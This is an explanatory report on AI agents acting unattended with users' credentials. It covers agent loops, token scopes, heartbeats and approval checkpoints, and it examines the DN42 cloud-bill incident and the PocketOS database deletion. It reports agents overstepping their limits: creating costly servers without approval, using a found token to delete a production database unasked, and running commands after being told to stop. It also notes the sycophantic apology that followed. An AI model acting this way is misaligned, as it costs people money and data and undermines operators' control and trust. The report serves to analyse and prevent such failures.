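# AI agents that run unattended with a user's credentials

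## How an agent runs without anyone watching

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The model itself only produces text, and a program around it, called the runtime, turns some of that text into actions such as running a command, sending an email or changing a database. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent running and gives it access. Much of that access comes through delegated credentials, which are keys, tokens, passwords or logged-in sessions that let the agent act with someone else's authority.

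An unattended run is a period when an agent works and no one is following its actions. It can last ten minutes or a whole weekend. Agents working with little or no supervision have run up a cloud bill of thousands of dollars in a day, deleted a company's database, emptied an inbox, acted in open-source projects under contributors' accounts, and exceeded the limits set for them in security evaluations. Researchers and lawyers are asking how well human approval works and who is responsible for the damage. The mechanisms behind these cases are much the same, and most are simple.

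### The agent loop

Suppose an operator types, "Tidy my calendar for next week and remove the duplicates." The runtime first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read. The context holds the agent's standing instructions, a description of each available tool (here, tools to list, change and delete events) and the operator's sentence. Some runtimes add much more. OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a language model of the user's choice to messaging apps, files and a scheduler. According to *Agents of Chaos*, a laboratory study of such agents by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), OpenClaw puts several text files into the context on every turn, including the agent's persona, its operating instructions and a profile of the user. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions.

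The model reads the context and produces a short, structured piece of text that names a tool and its settings, in this case a call to list all events from Monday to Friday. The text has no effect until the runtime acts on it. The runtime parses the text, finds the matching tool, checks whether its rules allow the call, attaches the credential and sends a request to the calendar provider, an external service that someone else runs. The provider returns a list of events, each with an identifier, a title, a start and end time and perhaps some guests. The runtime adds the list to the context and runs the model again on the longer text.

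Two calendar entries for Tuesday at three o'clock are titled "Dentist". The model next outputs a call to delete one of them. The service checks the credential, removes the event and returns a success code, which the runtime also adds to the context. After a few more rounds, the model writes "Your calendar is tidy" with no tool call, and the run ends. The two entries may have been appointments for two different children, since the success code means only that the deletion went through.

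The agent loop is the cycle in which the model reads its context, chooses an action, receives the result and continues. The transcript is the stored record of the messages, tool calls and results. Because every result becomes part of the next input, a small misreading early on can affect everything after it. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that went wrong because of an ambiguous request, with no attacker involved. The agent began with a basic diagnostic check of a machine's security. One tool call led to another, each defensible by itself, until the agent had changed the firewall and restarted services, and nobody could reach the machine.

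The runtime deserves as much attention as the model. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built tools to audit the source code of agents that run on a user's own computer, and tested them on 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw alone. They note that every stage between the user's goal and the final action, from building the prompt to checking permissions, runs with the full privileges of the person who launched the program, with no internal barrier to contain a fault in any one stage. A well-behaved model does not help if, for instance, a parser strips out its refusal or a permission check runs after the action it was supposed to control.

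### Credentials, scope and expiry

The calendar provider accepted the deletion because the request carried a valid credential. Agents commonly hold one of several kinds.

An API key is a long string that a service issues to an account, and a program sends it with each request. Many keys work until somebody revokes them. Some services let the owner restrict a key to certain actions, but owners often leave a key able to do everything the account can do.

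OAuth is a standard procedure that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The user approves the permissions listed on a consent page, and the service issues a token. The application sends this token with each request, and it often expires within an hour or so. The application usually also holds a refresh token, which it can use to get new ones while nobody is present, so an unattended run can continue after a token expires.

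A website keeps a user logged in with a cookie, a small piece of data that it stores in the browser after login and that the browser sends back with every page request. An agent that controls the browser acts as that user and can do whatever the user can do on the site, except where the site asks again for a password or a second factor.

Environment variables are named values that a program passes to the other programs it starts. They are a way of passing credentials rather than a separate type of credential, but they matter because developers often keep keys in them. When a developer starts an agent from a terminal window, the agent inherits all of these variables, including keys for systems unrelated to the task.

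A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits, and its expiry is when the service stops accepting it. With a read-only calendar token, the agent in the example could have listed both dentist appointments, but the service would have rejected its attempt to delete one. It could have deleted every event in the calendar if the token also allowed writing. Scopes describe kinds of action, and calendar providers do not offer one that covers only duplicates. Expiry limits how long a mistake can continue, but that is weak protection against software that can send hundreds of requests a minute.

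What an agent can reach also depends on where it runs. On a personal computer, OpenClaw can by default reach all local files, credentials and services, according to Shapira and colleagues. They put each of their agents on a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre, so that an owner could grant access to one service at a time, for example read-only access to Google Calendar through an OAuth token. Credentials can also leak through add-on "skills", packages that extend what an agent can do. Deng and colleagues warn that skills often mishandle configuration data and expose API keys and OAuth tokens while they run, even when their makers meant no harm.

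The provider receives the request to delete the dentist appointment along with a token, an event identifier and a network address. Its software checks that the token is genuine and current and that its scope covers deletion, then deletes the event. An OAuth token may also identify the application that holds it, so the provider can sometimes tell that the request came through an agent program. It usually cannot tell this from an inherited key or a browser session. In all these cases, the request does not show whether the action was chosen by the user, by the model on its own reading of the goal, or by a stranger whose email the model had just read and treated as an instruction.

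### How a run continues without a person

A person started the loop in the calendar example, but a scheduled job can start it automatically at a set time. Programmers call this a cron job, after the Unix program that does the same thing. An OpenClaw user can create one by asking for, say, a briefing at seven every morning. The job can run in its own session, separate from the main conversation, and send its result to a channel the user has picked.

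OpenClaw also has a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent at fixed intervals. The documented default is every 30 minutes, or every hour for users who connect to Anthropic's models through an OAuth or token login. At each heartbeat, the runtime sends the model a standard message with instructions to read a checklist file if there is one, follow it strictly, and reply with a fixed code word if nothing needs attention. A sample checklist in the documentation has the agent look for urgent unread email every 30 minutes and scan the calendar every two hours for meetings that need preparation. If the file exists but is empty, the runtime skips the heartbeat to save money. If there is no file, the heartbeat still runs and the model decides what to do.

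A heartbeat is a full turn, so the agent can answer an email or run a script as well as check whether anything needs attention. Heartbeats continue day and night unless the operator sets active hours. At the 30-minute setting, an agent on a computer left on from 6 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday can take up to 126 turns.

Users see little of this. When a reply starts or ends with the code word, the runtime removes the word and drops the whole reply if the remaining text is within a set limit, 300 characters by default. This spares users 48 messages a day reporting that nothing happened. But 300 characters is enough for two or three sentences, so if the agent deleted an event, mentioned it in one line and added the code word, the user would receive nothing. The system depends on the model using the code word only when it has nothing to report. Even a proper alert doesn't reach the user's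 phone by default, because the delivery target is "none" until the operator chooses a channel.

In a study by Shapira and colleagues in early 2026, agents made little use of this freedom. Scheduled tasks often failed to fire, and a person frequently had to restart a job or prompt the agent by hand. The agents could have written a list of next steps and worked through it over successive heartbeats, but they very rarely did. They tended to ask for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own. A software update partway through the study fixed some of the faults, but the researchers still did not see agents plan their own work in this way without explicit instructions. The study used Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, which newer models have since overtaken, so it is a poor guide to how much initiative an agent would show now. It does suggest that in early 2026 operators had usually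 set up long unattended runs on purpose.

### Records, readers and checkpoints

Operators are often reassured that the agent "logs everything". That can mean that a record exists, that a person can read it, or that a person reads it in time to intervene. A record can easily exist in a form no one can read, or be readable but go unread until it is too late to intervene.

According to OpenClaw's documentation, its web interface hides heartbeat messages and bare "nothing to report" replies from the chat history, but the underlying transcript can still contain them for later audit. Users can read the transcript if they know where the program stores it. An operator can also switch off alerts for a channel and leave the other indicators on. The heartbeat may then still run, but the runtime withholds the outgoing message.

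An agent can delete a calendar event in less than a second. If it does so at two in the morning, an operator who reads the transcript at breakfast may still be able to restore the event, since many calendar services keep deleted entries for a while. But if the deletion also sent cancellation notices, the guests will have received them hours earlier. A complete, readable transcript helps the operator repair the damage and find its cause, but it prevents damage only if someone reads it before the harmful step finishes or between one harmful step and the next.

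The alternative is to make the agent wait at a checkpoint, where it must stop until a person or an automatic check allows it to continue. The most familiar form is a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve one proposed action before it runs. For the calendar, the runtime could hold each deletion until the operator approves it, or it could automatically block more than five deletions in an hour, even while the operator is asleep. An instruction to the agent such as "ask me before you delete anything" is not a checkpoint in this sense. The model may well follow it, but if it doesn't, nothing in the software stops the deletion.

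Permission prompts can defeat the purpose of running an agent unattended. If a prompt appears at two in the morning, the run stalls until someone wakes up and answers it, and the operator loses the rest of the night's work. Operators therefore have a strong reason to approve whole classes of action in advance or turn the prompts off.

### How long the tasks are

That reason grows stronger as agents become able to finish longer tasks. The usual measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task several times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long the task took people. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time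 at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

In March 2025, the best models could finish tasks that would take a person about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026, using a task set that includes much longer work. According to a news report on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that would take a person several working days, and that length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

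Those days measure how long the work would take a person, not how long the agent runs. This confusion is common, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses it first in its list of questions. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. For example, an agent working at four times human speed would finish four eight-hour days of human work in eight hours, or overnight. An agent can also run for months on work that never gets difficult. By METR's method, a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and checking an inbox every half hour is a very short task no matter how long the agent keeps doing it.

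A 50% horizon also means that an agent often fails at tasks of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks roughly that long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who leaves such a task running overnight cannot easily tell in advance which group it falls into.

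Estimates of AI time horizons in hours are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon measured at 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Neither result casts doubt on the finding that time horizons are growing.

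For an operator, the kind of task probably matters more than these corrections. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. Tidying a calendar would take a person ten minutes, far below any current horizon. But to tell whether a second dentist appointment is a duplicate, an agent needs to know how many children the family has, and the calendar may not include that.

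## The DN42 network scan: a $6,531 cloud bill in a day

On 9 May 2026, an account named JertLinc3522 posted a request to the volunteers who run DN42, a hobbyist network built on the same technology as the backbone of the internet. Its members link their own machines over encrypted connections and practise routing traffic between them, sometimes before running a real network on the public internet. The poster introduced itself as a friendly AI agent whose user wanted it to join DN42 and make an index of the network. It had a key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and charges for the time they run, and it had to finish before the key expired the following week. About a day later the operator shut the agent down, and the AWS bill came to $6,531.30.

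The first-hand account is *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), a blog post of 13 May by a network engineer who takes part in DN42. Outsiders cannot easily check it. Logan Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, notes that the original request and a later email from the operator are either behind a login or missing from the public archive. The size and cause of the bill come from what the operator told the volunteers. One volunteer thought at the time that the request didn't read like an agent's work and suspected a scam.

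### What the operator approved

A newcomer joins DN42 by adding some short text files to its registry, a git repository (a shared collection of files with a history of every change). The newcomer submits the files as a pull request, a proposed change that a volunteer reviews and then merges or rejects. The agent instead opened an issue, which is a message to the maintainers, and asked an administrator to create the files, because its system instructions prevented it from writing code in git repositories. A volunteer pointed it to the registration guide and closed the issue. The agent replied that it could not write code there without its user's explicit permission, and was told to ask for it.

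Later the same day the agent opened a pull request. Accounts differ on what happened in between. According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI assistance, the agent asked for permission and the operator said yes. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, a trade-press report, omits this step and says the operator gave the agent full AWS access and a deadline. The operator plausibly did say yes, since the agent had kept to its rule until then, but the permission it needed was for writing code in a repository.

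So the operator supplied the goal, the AWS key and the deadline, and probably allowed the pull request. Neither retelling describes the operator approving the servers that caused the bill. InfoQ reports that the agent chose them itself, which fits the operator's later complaint about the cost. AWS did not need a separate approval because the key already allowed creating servers of that size.

### Servers for a scan that could not finish

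The agent planned a port scan, which sends packets to many addresses to find out which machines answer and what services they offer. It set up five AWS m8g.12xlarge servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit-per-second network connection. It also added load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, and Lambda functions, which are small programs that AWS runs on demand. InfoQ gives the planned speed as 20 gigabits per second with spare capacity, while *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS* gives 100 gigabits per second, with the scan repeated every hour.

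Neither speed would have been enough for the scan proposed in the pull request, which covered the whole of fd00::/8. This block of private internet addresses contains 2<sup>120</sup> addresses, or about 10<sup>36</sup>. That is room for 72 quadrillion local networks of the normal size, 2<sup>64</sup> addresses each. At 100 gigabits per second, a scanner can send roughly 145 million of the smallest packets each second, so it would need about 4,000 years to try every address in one such network. A volunteer in the chat roughly estimated a thousand years.

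A sensible scan would skip nearly all of this. DN42's registry lists the address ranges that members hold, and one volunteer suggested in the chat that existing records of the network's routes might already contain what the agent was looking for. InfoQ reports community estimates that a rented $5-a-month server could have handled the job.

The agent had described its servers in a CloudFormation template, a text file listing resources for AWS to create together. The operator later said that the agent had deployed the same template repeatedly, which duplicated the servers, load balancers and functions. This is an easy mistake for software to make, because AWS updates an existing set-up only if the template is submitted under that set-up's name, and otherwise builds a second one, even if the template is identical.

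The duplication, or something else the agent added, must explain most of the bill. AWS's list price for a server of this type is a little over $2 an hour in its Virginia data centres, so the original five would have cost around $260 for a full day. One volunteer later mentioned 30 servers, or six copies of the original set, but said this during an argument and was not giving a count. At the list price, running 30 servers for a day would account for only about a quarter of the bill.

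Meanwhile the agent kept urging the volunteers to hurry because its servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". The volunteers had still not merged its pull request when the operator stopped the agent, so it never got the registration it needed. Much of the money presumably went on idle servers.

### The volunteers' side

About two months earlier, another agent had filed a correct pull request, but its network never appeared in DN42's routing table, so the volunteers had reviewed a registration that nobody used. On the morning of 9 May, one of the volunteers asked in the group's chat channel why registrations by language models had surged.

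According to Lan Tian's post, port scans are fairly common on DN42, and many members don't object because a scan from outside can reveal a badly configured firewall. By custom and policy, anyone running a scan first announces it on the mailing list, lets members opt out and keeps to a reasonable rate. Many members run small rented servers with connections of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second. Traffic at 20 gigabits per second is 20 to 200 times what such a connection can carry. An hourly scan at that rate could have kept parts of the network unusable, though the agent's pull request described its data gathering as "unobtrusive".

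After reading the plan, several of the volunteers set out to make the agent waste money. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* quotes Lan Tian, who called it a "silent consensus" to use up the agent's AWS resources and its tokens, the units of text that model companies charge for. They had the agent calculate how long its scan would take. They also asked for an opt-out procedure, and the agent ended up building a website that listed members' "network color and happiness level". One volunteer sent it to a tarpit, a site that generates endless meaningless text to trap automated readers. The agent reported that the page contained only random words and no feedback it could act on.

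The bill is therefore a poor measure of what an agent spends when left alone. Lan Tian's post has a section on wasting the agent's outgoing AWS traffic, for which AWS charges extra. The operator blamed the repeated deployments, and nobody has shown how many of those the volunteers prompted. But the volunteers didn't give the agent its key or choose its servers, and the waste was possible only because the account had no working limit.

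After about 24 hours, the operator wrote on the pull request that the agent was off because it cost too much and there were many charges on the card. The operator also asked the volunteers to merge the request anyway and promised a smaller agent with a restricted AWS key and a speed limit of 100 megabits per second. About an hour later, the mailing list received an email requesting cryptocurrency donations to cover the bill. The volunteers refused, and one pointed out that DN42 was not a foundation with millions to spare. The operator later said that AWS had cut the charge from $6,531 to $1,894, so "bankrupted" in Lan Tian's title is best read as a joke.

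DN42 then adopted a rule that only real people can take part, InfoQ reports. Other volunteer projects have taken similar positions. *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that Libera.Chat, a chat network used by many open-source projects, reaffirmed its view that agent software able to "wander" should be banned, because earlier agents had caused trouble for administrators. Such rules save volunteers time, but they also exclude careful operators whose agents would have filed correct requests.

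### Why nobody saw the spending

AWS meters a customer's server use first and turns it into charges later, so the figures in Cost Explorer, its tool for viewing costs, can lag by up to 24 hours. AWS Budgets, which emails customers when their spending passes a chosen amount, uses the same delayed figures. According to the AWS documentation Kelly quotes, budget information updates up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and costs may keep rising after the customer gets the warning. A server that starts just after one update can run for half a day before its cost appears in the budget.

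CloudTrail, AWS's log of the requests made to an account, records the creation of a server within minutes. The account could therefore have had a record of five very large servers on the first afternoon, many hours before it showed their cost.

Spread evenly over 24 hours, $6,531.30 comes to about $272 an hour. At that rate, an alert ten minutes after the start would have come after about $45 of spending, and one after 24 hours would have come after the full amount. Spending was almost certainly uneven, because each new copy of the template added to the hourly cost. If the agent had started with one set of resources and added an identical set every hour, each set would have had to cost about $22 an hour to reach the same total, and the running total would have grown slowly at first.

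| Time until the alert | Spent so far, at a steady rate | Spent so far, with one more copy each hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $45 | $4 |
| 1 hour | $272 | $22 |
| 8 hours | $2,177 | $784 |
| 12 hours | $3,266 | $1,698 |
| 24 hours | $6,531 | $6,531 |

The right-hand column is hypothetical. It shows that a delay costs most when an agent is still adding resources, with the last hour alone costing about $520. If the agent had made all its copies early, the first hours would have cost more than the steady rate. The servers probably ran for less than 24 hours. Just after 1 p.m. on the first day, more than four hours after the agent's first message, a volunteer was still discussing what to do if it ever filed a pull request.

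As Kelly points out, the public record does not show whether the operator had set any AWS budget alerts, so we cannot conclude that they failed. The case does show that the account had no effective control. The argument that budget alerts are too slow for agents is based on AWS's own description of how often they update.

Faster billing data would not help an owner who never looks at it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, reports that Amazon itself spent $1.8 million on an AI coding project and did not notice for nearly five months, which a one-day billing delay cannot explain.

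### A rule about code and none about money

The agent followed the only restriction it mentioned, which was not to write code in a git repository without permission. A volunteer would have reviewed anything it submitted there and could have rejected a bad file at no cost. The agent then created servers by writing a template, which is also a kind of code but was not in a repository. Each mistake in the template cost money as soon as AWS accepted the request, and no known rule limited how much the agent could spend.

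An instruction such as "spend no more than $50" might have helped, given how the agent treated the rule about code. But the agent would have faced the same delay as its operator, and if it had checked the account's costs after an hour, it might well have seen a figure close to zero. To stay within the limit, it would have had to look up the price of everything it created and keep its own running total, including copies it did not realise it had made.

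According to chat logs that InfoQ cites, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A more capable model would probably have identified the scan as impossible, but its key would still have let it rent hundreds of processors without anyone's approval.

### Limits that would have held

The most reliable limits block a request before it can incur a charge. AWS lets an owner group several accounts into an organisation and attach service control policies to them. AWS checks these rules before it carries out a request, whatever the key would otherwise allow. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends a policy that denies expensive types of server. With such a policy, AWS would have refused the agent's request for its first large server and returned an error.

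InfoQ advises giving each agent its own account, so that the owner can set strict rules there without restricting anyone else. A separate account also makes the agent's resources easy to find and shut down, but it does not cap spending by itself, since the owner still pays for it. A hobbyist with a single account has to do the extra work of setting up an organisation first, because the rules do not apply to an organisation's main account. A company has to decide which data to share with the new account, and a job will fail if it needs something the company forgot to share.

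Denying large servers doesn't prevent an agent that keeps redeploying a template from starting a great many small ones, although Schmidt says that an agent limited to small servers "caps its own damage". AWS also sets quotas on how much an account can run at once, which it counts in virtual processors for ordinary servers. The five original servers needed 240 virtual processors, and a quota of 16 would have refused even one of them. At the same price per processor, 16 cost less than a dollar an hour. Load balancers and Lambda functions need limits of their own. These restrictions will also stop a legitimate job that needs a large machine for an afternoon until the owner changes the policy or AWS grants a higher quota, and an unattended run may lose a night waiting.

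Limits on servers do not cover every kind of spending. InfoQ also describes a three-person agency whose AWS bill was usually $10 to $15 a month. It was charged $14,000 in one day after thieves took an access key from one of its servers and used it to run Claude models. A ban on large servers would have stopped the DN42 agent, which used a key its owner had given it, but not the thieves, who needed no servers.

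An alert on creation is easier to add, because it blocks nothing. The owner sets CloudTrail to send a message whenever someone starts a large server or deploys a template. The $45 in the table assumes that a person reads this message at once and shuts the servers down, which is unlikely at three in the morning. An automatic response could disable the agent's key, but servers already running would keep costing money until someone stopped them. An expiry date on the key wouldn't stop them either. The DN42 agent's key was due to expire the following week, and its servers could have kept running after that. Alerts also bring false alarms, because many websites add servers automatically when busy, and an owner who gets 20 harmless messages a day will soon stop reading them.

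Some services can trigger alarms based on usage instead of cost. *Setting up real time budget alerts for AWS DevOps Agent usage*, on AWS's community site re:Post, explains how to do this for AWS DevOps Agent, which has no built-in way to cap its use or warn of high spending. The alarm adds up the day's investigations, chats and other tasks and alerts the team when the total passes a threshold. This avoids the billing delay, but someone has to build the alarm and choose a sensible threshold, and it covers only that service.

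The safeguard most people have in mind is a hard spending cap, where the provider stops the service at a set amount. AWS Budgets comes close, because it can automatically apply a policy that stops the account from creating anything more once spending passes a threshold. But it relies on delayed spending figures, so an agent can spend far beyond the threshold before the policy applies, and the policy leaves existing servers running. A low limit on the payment card doesn't cap spending either, because AWS charges customers after they have used the service, and they still owe the money if the bank declines the payment.

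A true cap would also do harm, because it would take a shop's website offline whether the spending came from an agent's mistake or from the shop's busiest day. Storing data also costs money, so a provider that enforced a cap strictly would eventually have to delete the data. Billing figures can be wrong too. *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a pricing error in Cost Explorer sent AWS customers estimates of up to $2.5 trillion. One customer who owed 19 cents got an estimate of $2.5 billion, and a cap that used that figure would have shut down the account. Caps are safest on an account that holds only the agent's work.

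Many operators cap what their agent spends on the language model, which protects them if the agent gets stuck in an endless loop. Such a cap would not have reduced the DN42 bill, which was for servers. Kelly proposes a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that checks each action before it runs and can block a new server until a person approves it. Waxell sells such a gateway, and Kelly admits that Waxell's budget feature counts spending on models but not cloud bills. Waiting for approval will also stall an overnight run. The gateway works only if the operator takes away the agent's own AWS key, because an agent that still has one can send requests straight to AWS.

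## PocketOS: a key the agent found and a database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to handle reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent helping to develop the software deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on. The agent did this with a single request to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. It came from Cursor, an AI code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It used a key it had found in a file, whereas the DN42 agent had used one that its operator gave it for the job.

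### What happened

The main account is a long post on X by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane wrote it just over a day after the deletion, while still trying to recover the data. Railway gave its side soon afterwards in a blog post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both posts describe the same basic sequence of events.

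The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers get them. It ran into a credential mismatch, which usually means that one part of a system rejected a key or password from another. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the block of cloud storage that holds a database's files. It needed a Railway token to do that, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that lead to its services.

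The agent then ran a one-line command that sent the token and a `volumeDelete` instruction to Railway's API, which programs use to control an account. The instruction identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and did not mention staging or production. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Railway's documentation warned that deleting a volume also deletes its backups, and PocketOS could no longer see those either.

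On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, but it didn't include firms that had signed up after it was made, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

Crane does not say whether anyone was watching the agent, or whether Cursor was set to run commands without asking. He describes the deletion as the agent's own initiative and does not mention anyone approving it, so the run was probably unattended, though perhaps short. He also accuses Cursor of failing to deliver the "Destructive Guardrails" that its documentation said could stop commands from destroying production environments. Cursor could have clarified how the agent was running, but Tom's Hardware had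 seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time Railway had recovered the data (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

### Where the accounts differ

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote in his post that Saturday that it had happened the previous afternoon, a day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, is filed under 27 April, the day Crane announced that the data was back.

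The dispute about the key is more important. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything, and that customers had been asking for narrower tokens for years. Abdelwahab replied that these existed. An account token gives access to everything the user can reach, a workspace token covers one team's workspace, and a project token covers one project and can be limited to one environment. Railway also supports OAuth for outside applications, with finer permissions. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice clear and that the easiest path gave more access than the work needed.

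Both are partly right. Railway's ordinary tokens could be limited in where they worked, but Abdelwahab describes no limit on what they could do there. A project token for PocketOS's production environment could presumably still have deleted the production volume. Crane was right that PocketOS could not simply create a token that could only manage domains.

*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports a slightly different version from Railway spokesperson Sarah Bedell, who said that a "rogue customer AI" had been granted a token with full permissions. Crane and Abdelwahab say the agent found the token on a developer's machine rather than being granted it.

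The OECD entry describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. In Crane's post, however, 30 hours is how long PocketOS had waited without learning whether Railway could recover the data. Customers were already working again by then, using the old backup. On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had said the company had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all of it back. Chandler's article, published a week later, repeats the story of the three-month-old backup but also quotes Bedell saying that Railway had restored the data. The data was most likely restored in part within about a day and in full within about three days. Nobody outside the two companies has checked that every record was restored.

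Bedell blamed much of the delay on a support engineer who thought a colleague was already handling the request. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up any, and that the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. Railway restored PocketOS's data from a copy that Crane did not know about, but Abdelwahab does not say which copy it was.

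### Which change would have prevented the loss?

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, while Railway puts more weight on the token and an outdated part of its API. To judge between these explanations, it helps to change one factor at a time and ask what would have happened.

The main rule the agent later quoted prohibited destructive git commands, such as overwriting a repository's history, unless the user explicitly asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule did not cover it. The agent also had a general rule against guessing, but a model has difficulty applying such a rule when it treats a guess as a fact. A clearer rule would probably have made the deletion less likely but could not have ruled it out. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member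 of Cursor's team attributed that to a critical bug in the mode meant to restrict the agent to planning.

A token limited to managing domains would have prevented the deletion, because Railway would have rejected the request. Keeping the token out of files the agent could read would also have prevented it. Either measure might have failed if the agent could find another key that allowed the deletion.

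If the API had required the volume's name as confirmation, the agent could have sent it in a second request. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That would probably have worked if the owner had read the message carefully and realised which volume it meant.

A delay before permanent deletion would have worked too. Railway's dashboard already kept a deleted volume for 48 hours in case the user changed their mind, but the API deleted it immediately. With the same delay on the API, PocketOS's service might still have gone down, but Crane, who contacted Railway within ten minutes of discovering the deletion, could have undone it that afternoon.

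With a daily backup stored elsewhere, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings, though the outage would still have happened. The backups would also have to be ones the token could not delete. An account token that can delete a database may be able to delete its backups too, even if they are in another building.

Railway therefore bears more responsibility than the phrase "rogue customer AI" suggests. It controlled the two changes that would have helped most, a narrower token and a delayed deletion, and it introduced the delay within a week. PocketOS was also at fault for leaving an account token where an agent could read it and for having no recent backup outside Railway.

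### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked this or read Railway's documentation, and had acted without being asked. "I violated every principle I was given," it wrote. Crane treats this as an admission, and several headlines called it a confession.

The agent's apology is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model answers a question like Crane's by producing text that fits its context, which by then contained the rules, the command, its result and a question from someone who had just lost a database. An apology that lists the broken rules fits that context well, whatever led to the command. The model can reread the transcript but has no separate memory of how it chose the command, so its explanation is a reconstruction. Live Science adds that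 AI agents can be sycophantic, telling users what they seem to want to hear.

Some of the agent's reply could be checked against a complete transcript, which would show whether anyone had requested the deletion and whether the agent had opened the documentation. Its claim that it guessed the volume belonged to staging is much harder to verify, but it affects which remedy would work. A clear "production" label on the volume might have stopped the agent if it had guessed wrong, but it might have ignored the label if it never considered which environment the volume belonged to.

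Anything the model wrote before the command would be better evidence, but Crane's post includes only the command and the apology. Researchers could also change one detail of the transcript at a time, such as the wording of the rule or the name of the volume, and rerun the model many times from the same point with each version. Comparing how often it deleted the volume in each version would tell us more about the cause than asking the model.

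Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro in *Nine seconds was all it took* that the agent's explanation was revealing. He blamed a failure of access control. That diagnosis does not depend on the explanation being true, because the token let the agent delete the database whatever its reason.

### How to limit what an agent's keys can do

The oldest remedy is least privilege, giving each program only the access it needs for its task. Crane asks for tokens that can be limited by operation, environment and resource. A domain token for PocketOS would then permit only adding and removing a domain, on a short list of services. The provider has to build these limits into its API and check them on every request. Many developers choose a broad token because with narrow ones they have to create more tokens, and jobs fail when a permission is missing.

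A forgotten token is less dangerous if it expires quickly, because an agent that finds it the next day cannot use it. Expiry helps little, though, if the agent can also read a refresh token. PocketOS's token was long-lived, and such keys are common. The security company GitGuardian counted nearly 23.8 million passwords, keys and other secrets in code that people published on GitHub during 2024, although some no longer worked.

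Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point told ITPro that an agent needs its own account, with minimal permissions and a record of its actions. The provider's log would then separate the agent's actions from the developer's, and the owner could cut off the agent without locking out any staff. But a separate account would not have stopped PocketOS's agent from using the domain token it found. The agent also has to run somewhere it cannot read the developer's files, such as a separate virtual machine.

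OAuth token exchange, which became an internet standard in 2020, connects the agent's identity to the user's. It works like this:

1. The developer logs in and receives a token. The agent's runtime has a token of its own.
2. The runtime sends both tokens to an authorization server, the system that issues tokens, and requests access to a particular service.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides how much access this agent may have on this developer's behalf.
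4. It issues a new token that names both of them, usually with a short lifetime.

The contents of a token for PocketOS might look like this (the names and permissions are invented):

```
{
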